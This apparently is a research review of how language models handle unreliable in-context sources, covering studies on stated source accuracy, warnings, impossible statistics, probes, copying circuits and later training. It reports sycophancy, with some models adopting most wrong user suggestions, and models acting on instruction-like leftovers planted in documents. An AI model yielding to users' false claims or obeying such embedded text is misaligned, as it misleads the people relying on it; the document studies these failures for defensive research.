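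Qwen3 32B can use information about a source's reliability in a different task. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, told six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters that a source had reported a certain probability of a coin landing heads, and that its past reports had been accurate 95% or 55% of the time. The models then saw some tosses. Only Qwen3 32B both discounted the report according to the source's reliability and dropped it when the tosses contradicted it. A model that ignores a reliability figure in an exam question may therefore still use one when the whole task is to estimate a probability.

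Newer commercial models respond to stated accuracy more consistently. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested two versions of GPT-5.6, called Terra and Luna, and two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, on MMLU-Pro questions that each model had answered correctly. A source with a stated accuracy of 20%, 50% or 90% then endorsed the wrong option that another model had found most plausible. All four models followed the source more often as its stated accuracy rose. In a separate test, the user backed one wrong option and an outside source backed another. When the models changed their answers, they sided more often with whichever of the two the prompt presented as more trustworthy, which usually meant siding against the user.

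These models differed greatly in how readily they changed their answers. Shapira and colleagues measured how often each one adopted a suggestion when half of the suggestions were wrong and half corrected a mistake the model had made. Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of those from credible sources such as experts and textbooks, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 would look much safer than Sonnet 5 in a test that used only false claims, but it also rejected many good corrections.

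### Documents that carry their own denial

A warning can be part of the document, like a retraction notice at the top of a scientific paper. The Negation Neglect study of May 2026 tested how models respond to such warnings when they read a document in the context window and when they are trained on it.

The researchers invented six false claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They generated documents that reported each claim as true, then added several sentences before and after each document saying the story was fabricated and readers should not believe it. They asked 50 questions per claim and measured how often the model's answers treated it as true. For Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, this belief rate was 2.5% at the start.

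The model usually rejected the claims when documents marked with warnings were in its context window, with a belief rate of 15.3%. When the researchers instead fine-tuned it on the same documents, the rate was 88.6%. Fine-tuning on documents without warnings gave 92.4%, so the warnings made almost no difference in training.

When a document is in the context window, the model has both the warning and the claim available as it answers. After fine-tuning, it has only what training left in its parameters, which was mostly the claim. Repeating the warning around every sentence that mentioned the claim did not help. Adding a correction that named the real winner, Noah Lyles, lowered the average belief rate to 39.9%. Putting the denial in the sentence itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", worked best, with belief rates of 0% and 7% for the two claims tested this way.

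Other labels failed in the same way. A smaller Qwen model stated the claims as fact more than 97% of the time after training on documents that labelled them as fiction or gave them a 3% chance of being true. A model could learn the documents without accepting the claim when the researchers added training examples that denied it, but belief returned quickly once they removed those examples and continued training.

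The 15.3% figure is the relevant one for search results and uploaded files. It is low, but six times the starting rate, even though the documents said at length that they were false. If we treat the averages as probabilities for a single answer, the rise from 2.5% to 15.3% is a log-odds shift of about 1.95, close to the 1.71 that remained in the small Qwen model after a warning about the professor's page. The comparison is rough because the questions and scoring were different, but it suggests that the large model may look so much more resistant partly because the claims were absurd to begin with. The same log-odds shift would raise an answer that started at 25% to 70%.

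### Why the results differ

Model size explains some of the variation. As a source's stated accuracy rose from 5% to 95%, Gemma 4 E2B barely reacted, while the 31-billion-parameter version went from almost never following the source to following it more than half the time. But the two models differed in more than size, since the small one reasoned before answering and the large one did not. Qwen3 32B disregarded the stated accuracy even though it is fairly large.

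The warnings differed in whether they told the model which source to distrust. Guo and colleagues named the excerpt and called it untrusted, whereas Ahdritz and Kleiman only advised models to discard the less trustworthy sources. A request to verify a document's statistics doesn't identify any source as bad. Because Guo and colleagues told the model which excerpt to distrust, misjudging the source can't explain the shift of 1.71 that remained in Qwen.

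The effect of a warning also depends on whether it marks the claim as false or the source as weak. A warning such as "The answer is not X" gives the model a conclusion. With "This page is untrusted", the model should answer as though the page were absent, since an untrusted page can still be right. This requires the model to keep a claim it has just read from affecting its answer. The documents about Ed Sheeran were easier in this respect because the warnings explicitly marked the story as false.

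The tests also differ in whether the model had another answer available. In a multiple-choice question, the model can discount the hint and choose another option. In the Olympic example, it had already learned who won. But a model given a piece of fan fiction that states an invented agency's budget has no other figure to use. Even if a warning halves the document's weight, the document's figure is still the most likely one, because nothing supports any other. The warning can change the answer only if it leads the model to answer "I don't know".

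In Bronder's small experiment with Claude Opus 5, a single record supplied the only available code, and the model was free to abstain. When the record was marked as unchecked, the model still gave that code half of the time, though this marking was milder than "untrusted".

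## Do models recognise the bad source while they repeat it?

In some reasoning traces, a model calls a source unreliable and then repeats its claim anyway. More often the trace contains no doubt, even when the model can easily find the flaw if asked to look.

### Two examples from Gemini 2.5 Pro

In one example from Ahdritz and Kleiman's summary task, Gemini had to write a factual summary of an invented agency from a Wikipedia-style article and a piece of fan fiction. Early in its trace, it described fan fiction as "creative writing, not a factual source". It wrote that it would mention activities such as grant programmes only if another document confirmed them, and none did. Even so, it drafted a sentence saying the agency might offer grants for irrigation and flood defences, and its final summary named the Climate Resilience Grant Program from the fan fiction.

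Some of the caution survived in the summary's wording that the agency "may" run such a programme. But a reader would take this as doubt about what the agency does, and would not guess that the programme came from a story. Ahdritz and Kleiman describe this as a common error, in which the model's own warnings have less and less effect as the trace goes on. A trace that discusses a bad document also repeats its content, which gives the model another place to copy from.

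The other example is Gemini's behaviour on the real news articles. It sometimes abstained, then called Reuters the more trustworthy source when Ahdritz and Kleiman asked why it had abstained. A model acting on that judgement would have given Reuters's detail. But the follow-up prompt asked whether the documents looked equally reliable, so Gemini may have compared them only after it had abstained.

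A model that repeats a bad source may know the source is bad and fail to act on that knowledge, or it may judge sources only when asked. Ahdritz and Kleiman lean towards the first explanation, because all their models could say which sources were better. But the models showed this ability separately from the test's tasks, so this doesn't show whether they judged the sources while answering.

### Impossible statistics in a workplace chat

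In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026), both at Amazon, studied the same gap in more than a million trials. They wrote workplace chats in which four sources disagree about a number and a colleague asks an AI assistant for its best estimate. In the three settings, an investment firm estimates what share of customers a company keeps, a marketing team estimates the return on an advertising campaign, and a health department estimates how many people have a disease. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, and two open-weight models, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think.

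Pradhan and Goley varied how one source, an analyst, presented a figure. In one version of the investment chat, the analyst puts customer retention at 75%, while a senior partner says 45%, a bank's report 48% and one of the company's customers 45%. Sometimes the analyst gives only the figure. Sometimes the analyst adds a plausible method, using 18 months of records for 2,400 accounts, and a 95% confidence interval, a range that shows how precise the estimate is. The valid interval runs from 72% to 78%. The fabricated one runs from 74.97% to 75.03%, which is far too narrow for 2,400 accounts. The usual formula gives a margin of error of

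*1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 1.7 percentage points*

so the interval could hardly be narrower than 73.3% to 76.7%. A margin of 0.03 points would take about 8 million accounts.

The flaws in the other settings are harder to see. In the fabricated marketing message, the analyst compares advertising results across 14 regions and reports a p-value of 0.00003. A p-value measures how surprising the result would be if the campaign had no effect. There are 3,432 ways to divide 14 regions into two equal groups, so a test that compares the real division with all the others can't produce a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. In the health chat, the analyst claims a correlation of 0.97 between data sources that are too noisy for a correlation much above 0.75.

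To measure the analyst's influence, Pradhan and Goley used what they call the Source Preference Index:

*index = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)*

A model that ignores the analyst scores 0, and one that adopts the analyst's figure scores 1. In the investment example, the other three sources average 46%. If the model answers 65%, the index is (65 − 46) / (75 − 46), or about 0.66.

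When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, a plausible method with valid statistics raised the index by about 0.45 compared with a bare claim. Replacing the valid statistics with impossible ones made little difference. The impossible statistics had about 74% of the extra influence that valid ones added to a description of the method. For example, if the method alone gave an index of 0.50 and valid statistics raised it to 0.60, impossible ones would raise it to about 0.57. Pradhan and Goley argue that a rational reader would give impossible statistics no more credit than no statistics, so the figure would be 0% instead of 74%.

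Technical language alone didn't sway the models much. When the analyst described a method that didn't suit the task, the message had little more influence than a bare claim. The models largely disregarded conflicts of interest, and disclosing one changed the index by only about 0.02. But those disclosures were easy to miss. One analyst only mentioned having used the same model "when I sourced them".

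The settings also differ widely, which the 74% figure doesn't show. In a separate breakdown, Pradhan and Goley calculated each source's share of the total influence on the estimate. The analyst's percentage share in the investment chats was as follows.

| Model | Method only | Method and valid interval | Method and impossible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60 | 72 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 66 | 44 |
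| GPT-5.4 | 45 | 62 | 46 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 35 | 65 | 51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35 | 48 | 43 |
| Qwen3 32B | 33 | 44 | 40 |

Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 gave the impossible interval almost no credit, as Pradhan and Goley say a rational reader should, while the other three models gave it some. But in the marketing and health chats, impossible statistics influenced all six models at least as much as valid ones did. These shares are a rougher measure than the index because they combine chats with different amounts of agreement between sources, but they suggest that much of the 74% comes from the two settings with less obvious flaws.

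### Finding the flaw when asked

To check whether the models could detect the flaws at all, Pradhan and Goley gave them the analyst's message by itself. They told each model that it was a statistical reviewer and asked it to look for problems. Every model found fault with every message, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only reviews that identified the specific flaw.

They also used another model to judge whether each reasoning trace from the chats showed doubt about the impossible statistic and whether it still endorsed the analyst. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the models, in per cent. GPT-5.4 appears only in the first column of results because OpenAI doesn't release its raw traces.

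| Flaw | Identified in isolation | Questioned in the chat | Analyst endorsed after questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval | 95–100 | 12–29 | 48–77 |
| P-value | 0–23 | 1–5 | 84–96 |
| Correlation | 20–97 | 1–6 | 32–96 |

The p-value result provides little evidence about a gap between knowledge and action, because the models mostly didn't know that anything was wrong. An expert might not know either, since the analyst never states in the message which test produced the figure. The interval is the best evidence of a gap. Models almost always identified the problem with it in isolation, but in most traces from the chats they didn't question it.

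When a model wrote in its trace that a statistic looked doubtful, it often relied on the statistic anyway. In one investment chat, Qwen wrote that the interval seemed "almost too precise", continued "assuming it's correct", and adopted the analyst's 75%. In a health chat, Opus wrote that the correlation of 0.97 could be a sign of overfitting, meaning that the analyst's model matched its own data too closely. It then cited the same 0.97 as a reason to give the analyst the most weight.

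Endorsing the analyst can be reasonable. A model might attribute the strange interval to a typing error and still prefer an analysis of 2,400 accounts to a partner's impression. Opus's treatment of the correlation is harder to defend, because it used the doubtful statistic itself as support. The rates are also approximate, since a human annotator and the judging model agreed in 81 of 100 cases on whether a trace questioned the statistic.

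A model may also find a flaw on request because it is generally ready to criticise. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, gave models a game log in which a source reported the points won in each round. The prompt also contained an independent record of one round, which was enough to show whether the source was honest. Qwen2.5 72B identified a lying source every time, but it also called an honest source a liar in 38% of cases where nothing in the game had changed. The models had to answer with one letter and no reasoning, so they might do better if they could reason first. Still, a correct accusation isn't good evidence of judgement if the model also accuses so many honest sources.

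### A checklist of the exact flaws

If models can find a flaw but don't look for it, an instruction to look might be enough. Pradhan and Goley added three such instructions to the prompt. General advice to think carefully about all the sources had little effect. An instruction to check that each source's statistics were consistent reduced the influence of impossible statistics in some models, but also that of valid ones.

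The third instruction was a checklist. The model had to check whether the precision fitted the sample size, whether any correlation exceeded what the measurements allowed, and whether the method suited the study, and then give less weight to sources that failed a check. Pradhan and Goley call this deliberately unrealistic, because whoever writes the prompt has to know the likely flaws in advance.

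The table shows the analyst's average index with and without the checklist, when the analyst disagreed with all the other sources.

| Model | Impossible, without | Impossible, with | Valid, without | Valid, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
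| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces "blanket skepticism rather than selective discernment". Sonnet and Opus both gave valid evidence much less weight with the checklist than without it. In OLMo and Qwen, the checklist increased the influence of impossible statistics.

But their conclusion is too pessimistic, because the models did use the checklist to tell good statistics from bad ones. With it, the difference between how they treated valid and impossible statistics grew in all six models, from 0.01 to 0.22 for Opus and from 0.10 to 0.28 for GPT-5.4, with only a small loss of trust in valid evidence. The checklist also raised some models' general trust in the analyst and lowered that of others.

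### What the models' internal signals show

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it recognises the bad source. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something from these numbers, such as whether the text contains a valid statistic.

Pradhan and Goley trained probes on activations from Qwen and OLMo, taken at the end of the prompt, before the model started to reason. One probe learned to separate suitable methods from unsuitable ones, and another to separate valid statistics from impossible ones. They trained each probe on one setting, such as investment, and tested it on another, so a probe that had only learned investment vocabulary would fail.

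Pradhan and Goley report the results as AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. On the full chats, the method probe scored 0.83 for Qwen and 0.92 for OLMo, while the statistics probe scored only 0.52 and 0.56. When the models read the analyst's message alone, the statistics probe scored 0.87 and 0.88. They conclude that the models have a signal for invalid numbers, but the presence of other sources suppresses it.

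The probes don't fully support the idea that models recognise invalid statistics. Some of the probes tested on isolated messages ranked them exactly backwards, putting the impossible statistics where the valid ones should have been. Pradhan and Goley counted a reversed ranking as a success because it still separated the two groups. But a signal that means "valid" in marketing and "invalid" in public health isn't a general sense that numbers are wrong, and it may reflect something superficial, such as the number of decimal places.

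A probe's failure to transfer between settings also doesn't show that the information is missing. When Pradhan and Goley trained and tested a probe on investment chats only, it scored 0.995 for OLMo. OLMo's activations therefore differed between the valid and impossible intervals, even with all the other sources present. But the two messages contain different digits, so the score doesn't show whether the activations reflected the interval being impossible or only the different digits.

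Even when a probe finds information in a model's activations, the model may not use it. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 medical messages, 144 of which described a hazard that needed attention. The model's answers identified only 45% of the hazards, but a probe on its activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the pattern seen in correct answers, they corrected at most 24% of the missed hazards. They infer that the model had near-perfect knowledge of the hazards but didn't use it.

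That overstates what the probe found, because the probe may have been responding partly to writing style rather than medical knowledge. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A probe that could only tell invented messages from real ones would score about 0.83 on this collection.

Experiments that change the activations and measure the effect on the answer are more informative. Pradhan and Goley scrambled the analyst's description in Qwen's input, then restored the original activations one layer at a time to see where the original estimate came back. The description strongly influenced the estimate when the analyst was alone, but barely did when most of the other sources agreed with the analyst. Valid and impossible statistics produced nearly identical patterns, which is better evidence that Qwen responded to the description's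 style without checking its numbers. But the researchers made Qwen answer immediately, so the result doesn't cover what happens during reasoning. Outsiders can't run such experiments on Claude or GPT models because their makers don't release the weights.

### Does reasoning help?

Pradhan and Goley found that written reasoning didn't make models better at spotting impossible statistics, although it gives them a chance to check a source. They compared four models with reasoning on and off, and in both cases impossible statistics had nearly the same influence as valid ones. They also tested versions of OLMo from successive stages of its training. Later versions, which developers had trained to reason, were better at discounting unsuitable methods but barely better at discounting impossible numbers.

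Irrelevant text can also mislead reasoning models. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested models on 11 sets of tasks, including question answering, mathematics and customer service, after adding random documents, old chat histories, or text that resembled the question but didn't help to answer it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with random documents and to 48.0 with text that resembled the question. These are harmonic means, which give more weight to low scores. For the larger drop, an ordinary average would fall from about 80 to 57.

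The more closely the added text resembled the question, the longer the models reasoned and the less accurate they became. Lee and colleagues also looked at attention, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. A small Qwen model gave more attention to the irrelevant sentences when it got simple arithmetic problems wrong than when it got them right.

A confusing text could make a model both reason longer and answer wrongly, so longer reasoning may not be causing the errors. All seven models in the main comparison were reasoning models, so the test can't show whether non-reasoning models do better. Most of the added text was irrelevant rather than false, so the benchmark is better evidence of how easily a model loses track of its task than of whether it believes a bad source.

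Comparisons between reasoning and non-reasoning models give mixed results. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested models on a graduate economics exam, an irrelevant passage reduced accuracy as much in models that reason by default as in models that can't reason. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) found that reasoning models were less robust than others in most of its scenarios and sometimes invented explanations to make faulty information seem sensible.

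Reasoning helped in other experiments. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without reasoning on questions that came with several documents. In 38% of the cases where reasoning helped, the version without it had failed to compare conflicting documents. *IRB* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions, found that reasoning models were more reliable when the search returned unhelpful documents but the model could answer without them.

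A possible explanation is that reasoning helps when the model can compare a claim with something else, such as another document or its own knowledge. This would also fit the SMeL Test, where o3 did much better than GPT-4o on contradictions but no better with a single source. But models don't always reason as much as they can. In *IRB*, all the models wrote less reasoning when they were given retrieved documents.

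### High confidence in a false answer

If a model detects that a source is unreliable, its confidence in its answer might fall even if it doesn't mention the problem. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* with three open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. They chose questions that a model usually answered correctly without any added text but usually got wrong when given a false passage. The model's uncertainty should have risen if it detected the conflict between the passage and its own knowledge.

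Before choosing each token, a model gives every possible token a score. Zhou, Medina and Chawla calculated uncertainty from the *K* highest scores, *s₁* to *s_K*:

*uncertainty = K / ((s₁ + 1) + … + (s_K + 1))*

Higher scores mean lower uncertainty. With two tokens scoring 34 and 4, the uncertainty is 2/40, or 0.05.

In all three models, uncertainty stayed low and varied less when they gave the false answers, and Gemma 3 12B was the most confident. Uncertainty was more stable in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which the researchers tested separately. A shorter version of the work is titled after its conclusion, *Uncertainty-Aware LLMs Fail to Flag Misleading Contexts*.

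This is at least partly because the prompt told the models to answer only with facts from the supplied sources, so a confident answer was appropriate if the passage was clear. The formula also doesn't show when two answers are nearly tied. The uncertainty is 0.05 whether two tokens score 19 each or 34 and 4. The researchers also calculated a separate measure of ambiguity, but found this uncertainty score more informative.

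Lee and colleagues found the opposite pattern with irrelevant text: models' answers became more uncertain as the number of distracting documents grew. The results are compatible because irrelevant text makes a question harder without answering it, whereas a false passage supplies a clear answer. Software that flags uncertain answers might therefore catch a model confused by irrelevant documents but miss one misled by a single clear falsehood.

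### Unused knowledge or a check that never happened?

Models sometimes recognise a problem and then ignore it, as Gemini did with the grant programme and Opus did with the correlation of 0.97. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) gives a similar example involving missing information. Under the instructions, a blank field meant "unknown", not "no". A Qwen model noted that the missing value could change the answer, then treated it as a "no", although it could have looked the value up.

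In the investment chats, though, the models usually expressed no doubt about the impossible interval in their traces. Opus questioned it in 15% of its traces and still endorsed the analyst in 65% of those. It therefore noticed the problem and endorsed the source anyway in about 10% of chats, and expressed no doubt in 85%. For Sonnet, the figures are about 14% and 71%. If the traces are a fair guide, the models usually didn't check the interval, although they could have.

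*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) suggests this may happen because models check whether they have enough information to answer, but not whether the information is true. In one example, a problem asks how much money Jones made but leaves out the price. With the added detail that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that it couldn't calculate the total. With an invented price of $3 instead, the model used the price without comment. That was reasonable, since the question began "Given that". But when questions about a supplied passage included an invented fact, some models went further and wrote that the passage itself contained it.

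Asking about credibility also seems to make models more critical. Pradhan and Goley repeated the investment chats, but asked the model which source it would rely on most instead of for an estimate. Opus chose the analyst in 98% of cases when the interval was valid, 94% when there was no interval, and only 52% when the interval was impossible. In the marketing and health chats, where the flaws were less obvious, it chose the analyst every time despite the impossible statistics.

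A trace may not record everything that affects an answer, so a model may notice a problem without writing about it. In the investment chats, Opus rarely questioned the impossible interval in writing, but it gave the interval no extra influence. It may have discounted the interval without saying so.

The two explanations probably apply to different kinds of bad source. A model can recognise fan fiction from its web address or its first few sentences, so if it repeats a claim from the story, it has probably recognised the source but failed to act on that. An impossible confidence interval looks normal until someone does the calculation, and a model asked only for an estimate has little reason to do it.

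## Why do training and architecture lead models to repeat their documents?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a model repeats a document it could recognise as poor, but they haven't proved any of them for large commercial models. The reasons concern the text models learn from, the parts of the network that copy text, the rewards developers use in later training, and the conventions of conversation. More than one may be right, since a network that copies easily could also have learned that people like answers taken from their documents.

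A good explanation should also fit the SMeL Test results, in which most models repeated a poor source when it was the only one provided but usually chose the better source when given two.

### Learning from unlabelled text

Ahdritz and Kleiman suspect that pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, leaves models poorly prepared to judge sources. The training text mixes documents of every kind in no particular order, mostly without identifying information such as web addresses, so a model has to learn to tell sources apart mainly by style.

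Models also rarely receive several documents on one subject together during pretraining, so a model can detect that a page is wrong only by comparing it with the knowledge stored in its weights, which doesn't cleanly record where each fact came from.

The prediction task probably encourages repetition because most documents are consistent, although some quote a claim in order to reject it. If a story gives an agency's budget as $9.5 billion and mentions the budget again later, the figure will almost certainly be the same. A model that predicts "$9.5 billion" the second time gets a better score, whether or not the agency exists.

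Some results fit this explanation. Models in the SMeL Test made more errors when the two sources wrote in similar styles, and the models Ashkinaze and colleagues tested could barely judge news sites by name alone. But pretraining must also teach models something about names, because the models Schuster and colleagues tested preferred government agencies to social media users.

Ahdritz and Kleiman offer this explanation in their discussion but didn't test it. A direct test would train two models on the same text, one with each document's web address attached and one without. Both would then get the same later training and be tested on the lone-source task. Models trained with such labels already exist, but they are small and lack modern later training. A second pair of models could differ only in whether related documents appeared together during training.

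Even a model trained with source labels might not learn to distrust unreliable sources. It could learn what text from fanfiction.net usually looks like, which would help it predict fan fiction, without learning to leave the site's claims out of factual answers.

### How a network copies text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which every layer adds to each token's list of activations. Each layer contains attention heads. At each token, a head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and adds information from the heavily weighted ones to the current token's list. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads.

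Some of these are induction heads, which complete repeated patterns. Suppose a document contains the words "tower opened 1899", and the model's answer has reached "tower opened". If each word is one token, two heads in different layers can supply the next one, in the way that *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes:

1. At "1899" in the document, a head in an earlier layer gives most of its weight to the token just before. It adds to the list for "1899" the information that "opened" came before it.
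2. At "opened" in the answer, a head in a later layer compares the current token with the information stored in the first step. It finds the match at "1899" and raises the probability that "1899" comes next.

The first step is needed because initially nothing stored at "1899" connects it with "opened". Neither step depends on who wrote the document or whether the date is right.

Induction heads follow this procedure even on nonsense, which gives researchers a way to find them. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes feeding a model a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy of the same sequence. As the model reads the copy, an induction head gives much of its attention to the token that followed the current one in the original sequence.

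*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that these heads play a major role in how models use context generally, beyond literal copying. The early evidence came from models with one to three layers. The heads appeared during training just as the models became better at using earlier text, and removing them made the models worse at it. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports similar evidence from a larger model, Llama 3 8B. Blocking the matching step in 1% of its induction heads reduced performance about as much as removing those heads completely.

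#### Copying without a repeated phrase

An induction head needs a repeated phrase, but an answer may be worded differently from the document. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found a broader tendency called contextual entrainment. All five models tested gave a higher probability to tokens that had already appeared, even irrelevant ones. When the word "Promotion" came before a question about the colour of a mango's flesh, "Promotion" became more likely as the answer. The effect appeared with and without instruction tuning, and it was stronger for false statements than for true ones.

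The wrong words seldom became likely enough to change the answer. They typically started with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the context made them 10 to 100 times more likely, so even a word that started at 1 in 1,000 would reach at most about 10%. In Niu and colleagues' questions about capital cities, the correct answer remained the most likely.

They then searched for the smallest set of heads that produced the effect in Llama 3.1 8B. For capital cities, the set contained 36 of the model's 1,024 heads. In one test, they told the model that Germany's capital was Moscow and then asked for Nigeria's. Berlin and Moscow were the second and fourth most likely tokens. Turning off the 36 heads dropped these tokens to 53rd and 68th and did little harm to the model's other abilities.

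*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) extended the finding to whole sentences in 26 models. A false statement such as "Tokyo is part of France" became a more likely answer to "Which country is Tokyo in?" when it came before the question. The effect was smaller in larger models. Niu and colleagues had found largely different heads for each kind of fact, but Liu and Chu also identified a shared set. Turning off 2% to 4% of the heads reduced the copying without hurting performance.

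Larger models can be less prone to copying false statements but more prone to copying random words. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a piece of context raised a wrong answer's logit, the raw score that a model turns into a probability. In the Cerebras-GPT family, a false statement raised it by 9.69 in the smallest model (111 million parameters) and 2.30 in the largest (13 billion). A random word raised its own logit by 0.82 in the smallest and 1.97 in the largest.

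Kukreja and colleagues conclude that larger models copy more readily but are also better at suppressing text that conflicts with their stored knowledge. They measured only the models' behaviour, so they didn't show that copying and suppression use separate circuits. If they are right, a large model would still have little protection from a claim about an invented agency, because it has no stored knowledge that contradicts the claim. That would fit the SMeL Test, where the larger Gemma 3 did no better than the smaller one when given only one source.

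### Heads that favour the document or memory

When a document contradicts what a model has learned, some attention heads (memory heads) promote the learned answer, while others (in-context heads) promote the document's. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) tested this with prompts such as a statement that Poland's capital is London, followed by a question about the country's capital. Memory heads promoted "Warsaw" and in-context heads promoted "London". Turning down a single memory head switched more than 80% of the predictions to the document's answer. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) also found heads with opposite roles, mostly in the middle and later layers.

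Li, Chen and Tong (2025) showed in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that the same head can act as a context head for one input and a memory head for another. They gave a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model either one false sentence about a capital city or a coherent passage supporting the same false answer. Two of the four most influential context heads in the single-sentence test acted as memory heads when the model had the passage. A developer therefore can't rely on turning off context heads to make a model resist false documents.

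Turning off more heads didn't always help either. When the model read a coherent false passage, it gave the correct answer a probability of 3%. This rose to 12% when Li and colleagues turned off the most useful head and to 24% when they turned off the top three, but only to 14% when they turned off the top ten. They think this is because a head's effect depends on the activations it receives from earlier layers, so changing one head alters what later heads do.

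*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), a study of 31 models, cites this result and also finds that the balance between memory and context is unstable. Rewording the question while keeping the false statement the same could change the share of memorised answers by as much as 95 percentage points in a single model.

#### A single switch

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B on prompts that contained a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", and an instruction either to ignore the context or to use only the context. They found a single direction in the model's activations, in the middle of the network, that separated the two cases.

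They found one at layer 16. A direction here is a fixed pattern of numbers, *u*, and the model's activations contain some amount of it. Minder and colleagues removed that amount and put in their own:

*new activations = old activations − (part along u) + c × u*

The model should answer "London" when *c* is 6 and "Paris" when *c* is −6, without any written instruction. A question counted as correct only if both settings gave the intended answer. The trained model answered 83% of questions correctly, compared with 95% when it had written instructions instead.

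The same direction worked in the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama, which had not had the special training. It achieved 73% there, well above written instructions. It also worked in the base model, which had only been pretrained, as long as the prompt included ten examples. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in a Gemma and a Mistral model.

Layers 12 to 16 seem to determine whether the model answers from the document or from memory, and later layers, especially layer 24, then seem to retrieve that answer. A later head could therefore retrieve the document's answer in one prompt and the memorized answer in another, which may explain why heads change roles.

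The switch doesn't show how a model judges a source, though. Minder and colleagues trained the model to choose between two options, so it isn't surprising that they found a two-way switch. They also used facts that the model knew. If the question is about an invented agency's budget, the model has no figure to recall when the switch is set to "memory". It should then abstain, which this experiment didn't test.

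Copying circuits are the explanation with the best experimental support, because researchers changed parts of the networks and saw the answers change. But most of this work tested short factual answers in models with no more than about 20 billion parameters. It shows how a document's words reach the answer, but doesn't fully explain why a model that can recognise fan fiction still uses it to answer.

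### What later training rewards

Developers train models to follow requests partly by rewarding answers that human or automated graders prefer. Suppose a grader has a question, a passage and two replies, one giving the figure in the passage and the other "I don't know". A grader who checks only whether the reply answers the question and agrees with the passage will prefer the first, even if the passage is fan fiction. Over many such comparisons, a model could learn that abstaining is nearly always a mistake when the context window contains an answer.

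Outsiders can't easily check this because developers rarely release the rewards they used, but researchers can compare a base model with a later version of the same model. Fouilhé and colleagues did this by giving models a false statement followed by a question. The table shows, in percentage points, how much later training changed the share of answers that gave the memorised fact.

| Facts | Qwen3 | Ministral 3 Instruct | Ministral 3 Reasoning |
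|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | −10.0 | +41.4 | −13.8 |
| Authors of books | −11.4 | +38.0 | +4.5 |
| Official languages | −31.8 | +10.0 | −18.1 |
| All six kinds | −12.7 | +20.9 | −5.0 |

After later training, Qwen3 relied more on the false statement, as the explanation predicts, but Ministral 3 Instruct relied on it much less. Fouilhé and colleagues compared both Ministral versions with the same base models, and the two versions changed in opposite directions overall. Later training can make a large difference, but it doesn't always make models more likely to repeat a document.

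Rewording the question sometimes changed the figures more than later training did, so another wording might have given different results. The experiment compared only the document's answer with the memorised one, so it can't show whether later training discourages models from declining to answer, which matters most when the only source is a poor one.

#### Stray instructions in a document

Training models to be helpful may make them too likely to act on a document's contents. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models to do tasks such as translating or polishing a text. Each text contained three harmless leftovers that resembled instructions, such as an editor's note to revise a paragraph or the words "Output as JSON". A model passed only if it did the user's task properly and followed none of the leftovers.

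Among Qwen3 models that didn't reason first, larger ones did worse. The pass rate fell from 66% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 38% for the one with 235 billion. Su and colleagues suggest that a small model treats the text as a single block, while a large one picks out the notes and takes them for something the user wants.

Reasoning lowered the scores of Qwen3's standard models of up to about 32 billion parameters but raised those of its mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Su and colleagues also trained a model by rewarding it for doing the task and ignoring the leftovers. This improved its robustness by up to 15.5% without harming its general ability to follow instructions.

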